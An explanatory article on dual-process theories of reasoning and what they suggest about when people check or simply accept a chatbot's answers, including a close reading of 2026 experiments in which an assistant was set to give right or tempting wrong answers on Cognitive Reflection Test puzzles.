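# Dual-process theory and how people respond to AI outputs: when they deliberate and when they accept

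## What are the two kinds of thinking, and what counts as accepting an AI's answer?

Dual-process theory is a family of psychological theories that people think in two ways, one quick and effortless, the other slow and effortful. People use quick thinking to brake for a pedestrian and slow thinking to fill in a tax return. Psychologists developed the theory largely to explain mistakes in logic puzzles and probability judgements. Researchers who study how people use artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed it to study why someone checks one of a chatbot's answers but accepts another without checking.

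### From a card puzzle to *Thinking, Fast and Slow*

The psychologist Jonathan Evans, in *Dual process theories*, finds versions of the idea that there are two kinds of thinking in ancient Greek philosophy and in Freud, and thinks no single author can count as its source. In research on reasoning, the term "dual process" first appeared in a 1975 paper by Evans and Peter Wason. It dealt with the four-card selection task, one of several standard puzzles in the field that Wason had invented. Evans (2008) describes the task in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, lie on a table showing A, D, 3 and 7. The participant has to work out which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with an A has a 3 on its reverse.

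The answer is A and 7, since only a card with an A and without a 3 could break the rule. About one person in ten gets this right. Most choose A and 3, or just A, seemingly because the rule mentions those cards, which psychologists call matching bias. But participants never gave this as their reason. They said they chose cards that would prove the rule true or false, as instructed. Wason and Evans concluded that an unconscious process had produced the choice and that participants had used conscious reasoning to justify it.

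Similar two-part schemes appeared in research on attention, learning and persuasion. In 1980 the social psychologist Shelly Chaiken separated "heuristic" from "systematic" responses to a persuasive message. A listener can rely on a rule of thumb, such as that experts are usually right, or can weigh the arguments. This is probably the closest precedent for the question about AI, since the listener is judging someone else's answer. In *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning*, Sloman (1996) contrasted an associative system, which works by similarity and by what tends to occur together, with a rule-based system that works on symbols.

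In 1999 Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, collected about a dozen dual-process theories and gave the two kinds of thinking they describe the neutral names System 1 and System 2. Stanovich and Richard West used the names again in 2000, and by 2004 the list had grown to 23 theories. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate, later used the names in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). System 1 works "automatically and quickly, with little or no effort", while System 2 directs attention to mental work that demands it, such as a complicated calculation, according to a passage from the book reproduced on the website Farnam Street.

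### What defines each type

By the time Kahneman's book came out, Evans and Stanovich had both given up the terms System 1 and System 2, which they thought wrongly suggest two single systems, each with its own place in the brain. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) went back to the older terms Type 1 and Type 2 processes. They also kept very few of the many attributes that earlier authors had attached to the two kinds of thinking as defining features.

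| | Type 1 process (intuition) | Type 2 process (deliberation) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Runs autonomously; does not need working memory | Needs working memory; allows "what if" thinking |
| Features that often go along | Fast, unconscious, associative, prone to bias | Slow, conscious, rule-based, more often correct |

Working memory is the limited store in which a person holds and handles information for a few seconds, such as the carried digit in a multiplication. A process is autonomous if it starts when its trigger appears and does not need higher-level control to run. For example, a literate adult who looks at a street sign reads it before deciding to. Autonomous processes are varied and include emotional reactions, inborn abilities and skills that long practice has made automatic. Type 2 processing is more uniform. Its central feature is what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling,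 the ability to keep a supposition separate from one's beliefs in order to reason about a situation that may not exist.

The features in the second row of the table don't define the two types, though people often treat them as if they did. Applying a rule in working memory is Type 2 processing even when a person does it quickly and carelessly. Emotion belongs on the Type 1 side, as Evans noted in 2008, but much Type 1 processing, such as reading the street sign, involves little or no feeling.

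Evans and Stanovich say that perhaps the most persistent fallacy about the theory is that Type 1 processes cause all bad thinking and Type 2 processes lead to right answers. Intuition does well in what they call a benign environment, one with useful cues that the person has practiced using. It does badly where no such cues exist, or where someone else has arranged the cues for profit, as in a supermarket's layout. Deliberation can also go wrong, for example when a person searches selectively for evidence. Other psychologists doubt that the two types are distinct, but the definitions are clear enough to work with.

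People also differ in how inclined they are to deliberate, apart from how good they are at it. Need for cognition is how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. Psychologists measure it with a questionnaire that John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced in 1982.

### The bat and the ball

The standard example of a tempting wrong answer comes from Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*:

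Together, a bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball. What is the price of the ball?

Most people think of 10 cents. To see why that fails, let the ball cost *x* dollars. The bat then costs *x* + 1.00, and the two together cost 1.10:

*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10
2*x* = 0.10
*x* = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

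Kahneman and Shane Frederick, quoted in Drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018), explained why people answer 10 cents: $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right size. Frederick also tried a problem in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. People got this one right far more often, even though the equation has the same form (the bagel costs 12 cents), so the algebra is not the obstacle. Presumably, no ready-made answer came to mind to stop them from calculating.

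Frederick had other evidence that the wrong answer comes first. On the answer sheets, people who ended with 5 cents had often written 10 cents and crossed it out, and nobody had done the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents also seem not to have noticed any difficulty. They guessed that 92% of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%.

Frederick combined the problem with two others of the same kind to make the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which is meant to measure whether people resist the first response that comes to mind. Psychologists still argue about how much else it measures. Of 3,428 people who took it, most of them American university students, 33% got none of the three problems right and 17% got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the best-scoring location, 48% got all three.

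### Does deliberation wait its turn?

Theorists disagree about how the two types of process fit together. Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman all favour a default-interventionist model, in which a Type 1 process produces an answer that stands unless Type 2 processing intervenes. In the bat-and-ball problem, 10 cents comes to mind, and the person either writes it down or stops to test it. In Kahneman and Frederick's version, the person has to endorse the intuitive answer through deliberation, but often does so casually.

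In Sloman's parallel model, both kinds of processing start together and each can reach its own answer. If the answers differ, the person has to settle the conflict. This fits the common experience of being drawn to an answer one knows is wrong. Evans and Stanovich object that Type 1 processing is usually much faster, so "the fast horse must wait for the slow horse" before any conflict could arise. They also argue that working memory is too limited to use on every question. The second objection seems stronger, although it relies on their own definition of Type 2 processing.

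Experiments on belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, show the kind of conflict that both models try to explain. In studies published in 1983, Evans and two colleagues asked people to judge whether conclusions followed logically from premises. In one argument, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow. People accepted invalid arguments as valid 71% of the time when the conclusion was believable, and 10% of the time when it was unbelievable. When later experimenters hurried participants or gave them something to remember while they reasoned, belief bias grew and logical accuracy fell. This is what one would expect if logical reasoning depends on working memory and the pull of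 a believable conclusion does not.

On the default-interventionist model, a chatbot user who notices nothing odd in an answer may not check it at all, whereas on the parallel model some checking begins with every answer, though it may finish too late to matter. Neither model transfers perfectly to chatbots, because people solving the bat-and-ball problem come up with 10 cents themselves, while a chatbot's answer arrives already worded and often with reasons attached. The user's Type 1 response is therefore probably more like an impression that the answer on the screen looks right than like having an answer of their own.

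### Reliance, overreliance and underreliance

Reliance means adopting an AI's output as one's own answer or decision, with or without deliberation. Overreliance is adopting the output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right.

Suppose Ana answers 100 questions with the help of an AI that is right on 80 of them and wrong on 20. Ana adopts 70 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, so Ana's reliance is 82 out of 100. The 12 wrong answers Ana adopts are cases of overreliance, and the 10 right answers Ana doesn't adopt are cases of underreliance. Ana's overreliance is 60% if measured against the AI's wrong answers, but only 12% if measured against all the questions. Ana's underreliance is 12.5% of the AI's right answers. Now suppose Ben, with the same AI, adopts 78 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. Ben's reliance is also 82 out of 100, but Ben's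 overreliance is 20% of the wrong answers and Ben's underreliance is 2.5% of the right ones. Ben is much better than Ana at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, even though their overall reliance is the same.

Automation bias, a related term from research on how people work with machines such as autopilots, is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead people to follow bad advice, which is overreliance, or to miss something the machine didn't flag, as when a writer overlooks a misspelling that the spell-checker didn't underline. Researchers who know the right answers can count cases of overreliance, but the count alone doesn't show whether automation bias or something else caused them.

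### Accepting is an outcome, deliberating is a process

Whether a person accepted or rejected an answer is a matter of outcome. Whether the person got there by intuition or deliberation is a matter of process. Any combination can occur:

| Case | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Accepted quickly | A cook asks a chatbot how many grams of flour make a cup and weighs out the figure it gives. |
| Accepted after thought | A tenant asks a chatbot about the notice period on a flat, finds the clause in the lease, sees that the two agree and uses the chatbot's date. |
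| Rejected quickly | A shopper sees that an AI wrote the summary above the search results and scrolls past it. |
| Rejected after thought | A traveller checks an AI's suggested train against the timetable, finds that it does not run on Sundays and picks another. |

Here, "quickly" means "without Type 2 processing". Each case can turn out well or badly. The cook's figure may be correct, and the tenant may have misread the lease and overrelied on the AI despite thinking carefully.

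An acceptance rate lumps the cook and the tenant together. The problem is easy to state in symbols. Let *d* be the share of answers that a user deliberates about, *t* the share of those that the user accepts, and *q* the share accepted among the rest. The overall acceptance rate is then

*A* = (1 − *d*)*q* + *dt*

An experimenter who records only acceptances knows *A* but not the other three quantities. Two very different users could both produce the earlier figure of 82%. One might deliberate about a tenth of the answers, accept a tenth of those, and accept nine-tenths of the rest: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Another might deliberate about nine-tenths of the answers, accept nine-tenths of those, and accept a tenth of the rest: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Out of 100 answers, the first user accepted 81 without deliberating, and the second accepted 81 after deliberating.

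Looking separately at the AI's right and wrong answers helps somewhat in judging whether a user checked them. Checking should catch some errors, so a user who adopts nearly all the wrong answers has probably not checked much, though they may have checked and lacked the knowledge to spot the mistakes. Response times are also an imperfect clue, because speed only tends to go with Type 1 processing. An expert may test an answer in a second or two, and a slow reader may spend a minute on one without questioning it.

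Asking people how they decided is even riskier, as the card puzzle showed. In a 1976 follow-up, Evans and Wason gave different groups different solutions to a reasoning problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked for a justification. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they had received, and were generally confident in those reasons. The study didn't involve AI, but a chatbot user is in much the same position and may come up with a fluent explanation of why an answer is right only after accepting it.

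## What makes a person stop and think about an answer?

If intuition supplies an answer and deliberation follows only sometimes, something must trigger deliberation. Dual-process theorists were slow to explain what. Many held that Type 2 (deliberative) processing monitors the output of Type 1 (intuitive) processes and starts when something looks wrong. Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler objected in *What makes us think?* (2015) that deliberation would then have to be running already to start itself.

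Psychologists have proposed several triggers, some of them in research on persuasion and attitudes. An invented case makes them easier to compare. Dana has a headache and a new box of painkillers, and asks a chatbot how many to take. The chatbot answers that adults should take two tablets every four hours. The right dose of this fictional drug is one tablet. The leaflet is in a kitchen drawer, so checking would take about a minute.

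### Two answers that clash

Pennycook and colleagues propose that people stop and think when their intuitions conflict, and illustrate this with a problem from earlier research. In the problem, researchers tested 1,000 people, 995 nurses and 5 doctors. Paul, picked at random from the group, is 34, well spoken and devoted to his career, and has a beautiful home in a posh suburb. Is Paul more likely to be a nurse or a doctor?

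People strongly favour "doctor", but the numbers point the other way. If the description is *L* times as common among doctors as among nurses, the odds that Paul is a doctor are

(5 / 995) × *L* = *L* / 199

so "doctor" is the better answer only if *L* is above 199.

In the first stage of Pennycook and colleagues' model, a problem like this prompts two or more intuitive answers, some faster than others. The description suggests "doctor", and the lopsided numbers suggest "nurse" a little more slowly. Some psychologists take this as a sign that intuition can itself be logical. The second stage is a check for conflict between the answers. If no conflict is detected, the person accepts the fastest answer after a cursory look. If one is detected, the person deliberates, which is the third stage.

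People who deliberate may still keep their first answer. They may "decouple", setting that answer aside to consider another, or rationalize, looking for reasons to keep it. Rationalizing seems to be common. People take longer over Paul's problem than over a version in which the numbers and the description agree, even when they answer "doctor". In the card puzzle, people also spend much of their time looking at the cards they eventually choose.

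Researchers disagree about how reliably people notice a conflict. *Biased but in Doubt* (2011) argues that detection is flawless and nearly effortless, based on how confident people were in their wrong answers. Pennycook and colleagues think it sometimes fails. They gave 62 students 132 quick versions of the problem, each with a single trait, such as "kind", and two groups, such as nannies and politicians. They predicted that the students who relied most on stereotypes would not slow down for conflicts, and they conclude from their experiments that some conflicts go unnoticed. They also cite a 2015 study of a different problem, in which 44% of participants were no less confident in their biased answers when there was a conflict than when there was none. The case for occasional failure seems stronger, because average confidence can drop even if many people notice nothing. *When Type 2 Processing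 Misfires* (2022) suggests that people may miss a conflict because one intuition is so much stronger than the other.

Suppose Dana vaguely remembers taking one tablet from a similar box last year. The chatbot's answer, two, is already on the screen, while the memory is fainter and slower to come to mind. If it doesn't come in time, Dana takes two tablets. If it does, Dana may open the drawer to check, or may decide that the new tablets must be weaker than the old ones, which takes effort but still ends in overreliance.

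### An answer that feels right

The three-stage model leaves out how right the first answer feels, because the experiments behind it did not measure this. In 2009 the psychologist Valerie Thompson proposed that Type 1 processes produce both an answer and a "feeling of rightness" about it. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) explain that people monitor their reasoning through this feeling, keeping the answer when it is strong and thinking again when it is weak. In a review from the same year, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) distinguish this feeling from final confidence, which is how likely a person thinks their final answer is to be correct.

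In 2011 Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook tested the idea by asking people to answer each problem twice. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, rated how right it felt, and then took as long as they liked to give a second. The less right the first answer felt, the longer they spent on the second and the more often they changed their minds.

The feeling depends largely on fluency, or how quickly and easily an answer comes to mind. *Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking* cites both Thompson's experiments and a 2007 paper by Alter and colleagues as evidence for this. Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy, since the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem, "10 cents", comes to mind very easily.

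The evidence that fluent wording also discourages people from checking an answer is weaker. Alter and colleagues reported that people solved more problems with tempting wrong answers when the problems were in a hard-to-read font. In 2015 a team that included Frederick, Thompson and Pennycook pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect, so making a text harder to read doesn't necessarily make its reader more careful.

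Still, a chatbot's answers are fluent whether or not they are right. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, suggest that readers find fluent text easier to process and therefore more credible. They showed 405 people in Poland four short health texts as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Two were true and two were false, including one that promoted drinking urine as a therapy. Participants could generally tell the true texts from the false ones, but they found the false ones more credible as a ChatGPT conversation or forum post than as an article.

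This is worrying for someone in Dana's position, but fluency probably isn't the cause. The experimenters kept length and structure as similar as they could across the formats, and forum posts, which few people consider polished, had the same effect as ChatGPT. Perhaps a conversational format is reassuring in itself. The experiment measured credibility, so it can't show whether people deliberated less.

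### Wanting to think, and being able to

A person with a weak feeling of rightness about an answer still needs time to reconsider it. The social psychologist Russell Fazio included this point in his 1990 MODE model ("motivation and opportunity as determinants"), which describes how attitudes, meaning evaluations of things as good or bad, guide behaviour. In the spontaneous process, an attitude comes to mind automatically when a person encounters the thing, and it affects what they see and do. In the deliberative process, the person works through the details. According to Fazio and Olson (2013), in *The MODE model*, motivation makes no difference without opportunity, meaning time and mental resources.

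In a 1990 experiment, Sanbonmatsu and Fazio described the departments of two shops to participants. One shop was better in general, but the other had the better camera department. Participants first formed an overall impression of each shop. Then the experimenters asked them where they would buy a camera. To answer well, they had to remember details they'd had no reason to focus on earlier. Some participants expected to explain their choice in public, which gave them a motive to get it right, and some had to answer in a hurry. Those who had both a motive and enough time were more likely to pick the shop with the better cameras. The others tended to go by their overall impression.

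Similarly, Dana may judge a chatbot's answer about doses by a good overall impression formed when it helped with recipes and emails. To do better, Dana would have to ask how reliable the chatbot is on questions about doses. According to the MODE model, Dana will do that only with both a reason to bother and time to think. The original model was more about choices than messages, but *The MODE Model and Its Implications for Studying the Media* (Ewoldsen, Rhodes and Fazio, 2014) also applies it to how people process messages.

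Motivation can also make people judge evidence more fairly. People tend to rate a study of the death penalty as better conducted when its conclusion agrees with their own view, especially if that view comes readily to mind. Schuette and Fazio found in 1995 that this bias shrank when participants expected their ratings to be compared with an expert panel's and expected to discuss any differences.

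### How sure is sure enough?

The MODE model leaves open how much thinking a motivated person will do. Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, which grew out of the 1980 distinction between following a rule of thumb and weighing the arguments, gives an answer. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, base it on two principles. By the least effort principle, people prefer the easier way of reaching a judgement. By the sufficiency principle, they put in more effort when they are less confident than they want to be. The amount of effort depends on the gap:

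gap = desired confidence − actual confidence

If a rule of thumb such as "experts know best" closes the gap, the person stops there. Otherwise the person turns to systematic processing, if able, and continues until the gap closes.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the chatbot's answer leaves Dana 80% sure of the dose. For an ordinary headache, Dana wants to be 75% sure, so there is no gap and no reason to look further. If the tablets are for Dana's elderly father, who takes several other medicines, Dana might want to be 95% sure, and the same answer would leave a gap of 15 points. A contradiction can also create a gap by lowering Dana's actual confidence. If Dana remembers that last year's dose was one tablet, that confidence might fall to 50%, and Dana would then have reason to think further even about an ordinary headache.

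Experiments on persuasion suggest that either high stakes or a surprise can be enough to make people think carefully. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) had people read a message with two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable person. Readers who expected to discuss the topic later were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, and the source's likability made no difference to them. Readers who expected to discuss something else were persuaded more by a likable source. In a later experiment by Maheswaran and Chaiken, people who thought the task was important processed the message systematically whether or not it fitted their expectations. Those who thought it unimportant did so only when the message clashed with what they expected.

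In the model, people want to be right, but they also want to defend beliefs they care about and make a good impression on others. The last two motives can also produce careful thinking, but it is selective, and people are usually unaware of the bias. If Dana has a pounding headache and would rather take two tablets than one, Dana may study the chatbot's reasons closely and find them convincing.

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model makes a similar distinction. People on its central route to persuasion weigh the content of a message, while those on its peripheral route respond to cues such as the source's attractiveness or the message's style. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero use this model to argue that people seeking health information may badly want to get it right but be unable to judge what they read, so they rely on the peripheral route. Dana probably can't judge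 a chatbot's account of how the liver breaks down a painkiller. But people who can't evaluate an argument may still be able to look up its conclusion, as Dana could just by finding the leaflet.

### Do people believe a claim before they judge it?

Psychologists disagree about whether people accept a claim as soon as they read and understand it. Descartes thought that people can understand a claim before deciding whether it is true. Spinoza thought that understanding a claim already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it is a second step that takes extra effort. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, sided with Spinoza. They compare the mind to a library that labels only its fiction, so a new novel looks like nonfiction until it is labelled.

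If Spinoza was right, interrupting people while they assess a claim should leave them believing false claims but should do no harm to true ones. Gilbert and colleagues asked 35 students to learn what they said were words in Hopi, a Native American language. The words were really nonsense. The students read sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", and after most of them the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Later they tried to identify which sentences were true and which were false:

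| | Without interruption | With interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences correctly identified | 55% | 58% |
| False sentences correctly identified | 55% | 35% |

Spinoza's view predicts this pattern. The students do not seem to have guessed "true" whenever they were unsure, because when they misjudged sentences they had never seen, they called them false more often than true. But the evidence is fairly weak, because each student saw only two interrupted false sentences. The share of false sentences that students took to be true rose from 21% to 33% with interruption, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

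Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, used material with more obvious consequences, asking participants to act as judges in robbery cases. As Marsh and Yang (2017) describe it, the reports printed true statements in black and false ones in red, and the false ones made the crime look either worse or milder. Some participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a string of numbers while they read. *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, a 2007 blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, reports that these distracted readers recommended 5.83 years in prison when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it worse. Readers who could concentrate recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years. The false statements swayed the distracted readers much more, even though they knew that red meant false.

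Later experiments suggest that belief is not automatic for every kind of claim. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, point out that nothing follows from learning that a twyrin is not a doctor, so the students had no reason to put effort into it. By contrast, a good deal follows if "Patrick is a good father" is false. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment in 2005 with statements like this, they did not find automatic acceptance. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, and less often when they were implausible. In other studies, people who had to make quick judgements leaned towards "true" when they had to choose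 between "true" and "false", but not when they could also say they were undecided. This criticism doesn't apply to the original Hopi experiment, which included a "no information" button.

Gilbert's view still has defenders. In three experiments in *Illusory implications* (2025), participants came across statements such as the claim that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903. This changed how true they thought related claims were, such as the claim that the race went ahead during the world wars. Familiarity can't easily explain this, because it should make every claim seem truer, and some statements made related claims seem less true. Participants had apparently accepted the statements and drawn conclusions from them. This is good evidence that people accept claims they have not examined, though it doesn't show that they accept every claim they understand.

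Sperber and colleagues think people monitor what others tell them from the start. They call this epistemic vigilance and compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they also track where everyone is going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly. Similarly, a listener may work out what a message would mean if it were true while also assessing whether to trust it. Their main argument against trust by default resembles Pennycook and colleagues' objection to deliberation that starts itself. If people examine a claim only when circumstances call for it, they need a way to recognize those circumstances, and that already requires vigilance.

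A defender of Gilbert could reply that an automatic alarm that takes little effort would be enough. The two views would then differ only on whether the alarm goes off before or after the belief has formed. Research on misinformation does not suggest that people are especially gullible. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero cite a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, in which people rejected true information online more often than they accepted false information. But people asked to judge a claim's truth in an experiment are probably more alert than people who just want to know how many tablets to take.

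It is also unclear how well vigilance towards people carries over to chatbots. Sperber and colleagues think this vigilance evolved mainly to deal with deception by people whose interests differ from ours. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (2013), Sperber argues that it also helps keep speakers honest. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose usually has no motive that Dana could detect, and it may sound the same as when it is right.

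### Where the theories disagree about Dana

Nobody developed these theories with chatbots in mind, so the predictions in this table are extrapolations.

| | The answer is fluent | It contradicts a belief | Dana is in a hurry | The stakes are high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict detection | A rival answer is easier to miss | Dana deliberates if the conflict registers | Dana may notice a conflict but has little time to resolve it | No direct effect |
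| Feeling of rightness | Stronger feeling, less checking | Weaker feeling, more checking | Dana keeps the first answer even if it feels doubtful | No direct effect |
| MODE model | Little effect by itself | Little effect without motivation and time | Dana goes by an overall impression of the chatbot | Dana deliberates, given time |
| Heuristic-systematic model | Actual confidence rises, so the gap shrinks | Actual confidence falls, so the gap grows | Dana uses a rule of thumb, even if a gap remains | Desired confidence rises, so the gap grows |
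| Gilbert's account | Dana believes the answer on reading it | Dana believes it at first, then may reject it | The first belief survives | Dana still believes it at first, but may work harder to reject it |
| Epistemic vigilance | Dana still assesses whether to trust it | Vigilance rises while Dana reads | Dana may cut the assessment short | Vigilance rises |

The theories differ most clearly when a fluent answer contradicts nothing Dana believes but a mistake would be serious. If Dana is choosing a dose for an elderly father and has plenty of time, the MODE and heuristic-systematic models predict that Dana will check the answer. On the conflict and feeling-of-rightness accounts, nothing about the answer prompts a check. The theories disagree partly because they differ in scope. Pennycook and colleagues deliberately set aside influences from outside the problem, such as instructions and a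 person's liking for analytic thought, without denying that they matter. The feeling of rightness also fits naturally into Chaiken's model as a source of actual confidence, with the stakes setting how much confidence is enough.

Gilbert and Sperber are harder to reconcile. Suppose Dana half remembers that the dose was one tablet, reads "two" and has to run for a train. On Gilbert's account, Dana had no time to take the second step and leaves believing two is right. On Sperber's, the clash could have registered while Dana was reading, so Dana may well leave with a doubt. Dana might take two tablets either way, so a record of what Dana did could not show which account is right. A better test would be to ask Dana on the train what the right dose is, and to allow "not sure" as an answer.

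## What happens when people can ask an AI about problems that mislead intuition?

Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer can test whether chatbot users stop to think. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School gave people such puzzles along with an AI assistant that was wrong about half the time. Most of those who asked it for help ended up with its answer, right or wrong. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their figures leave little doubt that people relied on the assistant, but it is harder to establish whether those people had stopped thinking.

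### A chatbot with hidden instructions

The preprint, posted in January 2026, reports three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials (one person answering one question). Shaw and Nave preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses in advance. Everyone typed their own answers to seven reworded questions of the kind found in the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), such as the bat-and-ball problem. Most also had a chat window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which they could use freely or ignore.

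Instructions unknown to the participants made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. In the bat-and-ball problem, those answers would be 5 cents and 10 cents.

In Study 1, 359 people took the test in a university laboratory, 121 of them without the assistant and 238 with it.

| | No assistant | Assistant set to be right | Assistant set to be wrong |
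|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Questions on which people consulted it | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Its answer followed, once consulted | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

When people asked the AI, they rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones, so they were somewhat discerning. But they still followed about four in five of the wrong answers, a high rate of overreliance.

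Having the assistant also made people more confident. They rated their overall confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, 11.7 points above the group without it. People whose assistant happened to be wrong more often were not reliably less confident.

### How much of the pattern comes from consulting and copying?

Shaw and Nave call the swing in accuracy, up when the AI was right and down when it was wrong, the behavioural signature of cognitive surrender. A short calculation, which is not theirs, produces nearly the same swing from the other two rows of the table. Let *c* be the share of questions on which people consulted the assistant, *a* the share of those that they then answered correctly, and *b* the accuracy of people working alone. Then

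accuracy = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

Assume that people who didn't consult the assistant did as well as the group without one, and that everyone who rejected a wrong answer went on to give the right one. This gives

assistant right: 0.544 × 0.927 + 0.456 × 0.458 ≈ 71%
assistant wrong: 0.528 × 0.202 + 0.472 × 0.458 ≈ 32%

The observed figures were 71.0% and 31.5%. The first assumption seems reasonable, because in Study 2 people who rarely consulted the assistant did about as well as people without it. The second is slightly too optimistic, because across the three studies about a quarter of those who rejected a wrong answer still got the question wrong. Adjusting for that lowers the second calculated figure to about 29%. With or without this adjustment, the rates of consulting and copying account for the accuracy pattern, and the calculation doesn't include any measure of how deeply people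 thought.

Even the copying rate can overstate the assistant's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents would count as following the assistant when it said 10 cents. Suppose those who consulted it would have got 45.8% right on their own, like the group without it. Wrong advice then cut their accuracy to 20.2% at most, turning a little over half of the answers that would have been right into wrong ones. Right advice raised their accuracy to 92.7%, correcting about 87% of the answers that would have been wrong. People who would have been right were apparently harder to sway, perhaps because some had already worked the problem out. The people who consulted the assistant may well have been weaker at these puzzles than average, in which case the wrong advice did less harm than this estimate suggests.

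An assistant that was wrong half the time therefore did not make people less accurate overall. Their accuracy was 71.0% when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which averages to about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people on their own. The gap was similar under ordinary conditions in the later studies, at 51.9% with the assistant and 46.9% without it in Study 2, and 49.6% and 42.4% in Study 3. People do worse than they would alone when the AI is wrong, as Shaw and Nave emphasize, but many of its errors replaced errors that people would have made anyway.

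### Thirty seconds a question

If people follow wrong advice when they don't deliberate, a deadline should make them follow it more often. In Study 2, 485 people took the test in the laboratory or online, and 228 of them had only 30 seconds for each question. Everyone had the assistant on all but one question, which was placed at random and served as the comparison. Questions not answered in time were counted as wrong.

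Shaw and Nave also divided participants into those who consulted the assistant at least twice ("AI-Users") and those who consulted it once or never ("Independents"). Accuracy fell under the deadline in every case:

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the assistant | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Independents | 51.5% | 34.0% |
| AI-Users, assistant right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| AI-Users, assistant wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

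Hurried people who had good advice did much better than unhurried people who had no advice, and Shaw and Nave describe the assistant as a buffer against time pressure. That description is fair up to a point, but people chose whether to be AI-Users, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

People consulted the assistant no more often under a deadline (49.9% of questions) than without one (53.9%). When they did consult it, they were also no more likely to follow its wrong answers under the deadline (72.3%) than without it (74.6%). They followed fewer of its right answers under the deadline (67.4%, compared with 80.3%), perhaps because some ran out of time before they could type them in. However, the difference between the deadline's effects on following right and wrong advice was not statistically significant.

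When Shaw and Nave pooled all three studies, they did find that time pressure favoured surrender, meaning following a wrong answer, over rejecting it and answering correctly. Under the deadline, the share who rejected the wrong answer and answered correctly fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. But the share who rejected it and then made their own mistake rose by about 8 points, so surrender grew by only about 4. The deadline seems mainly to have stopped people from solving the puzzles. People who consulted the assistant may not have deliberated much even without a time limit, so the deadline had little deliberation to remove. Or most may have already decided to trust the assistant, and acting on that decision takes little time.

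### Paying people and telling them the score

Study 3 was meant to encourage deliberation instead. Of 450 people recruited online, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they were right. The other 212 received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
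| Correct when it was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when it was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right advice followed, once consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice rejected, once consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Without pay and feedback, people rejected 12.4% of the assistant's right answers and 20.0% of its wrong ones, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. With pay and feedback, the share of wrong answers they rejected more than doubled, and they followed slightly more of the right ones. They became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is the paper's best evidence that thinking made a difference. If pay and feedback had only made people lose faith in the assistant, they would have rejected more of its right answers too.

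People still followed more than half of the wrong answers they asked for. AI-Users were still about 44 points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, down from about 50. People working alone improved more than people with a wrong assistant (22 points against 15). Much of the benefit may therefore have come from trying harder at the puzzles rather than from being more suspicious of the AI.

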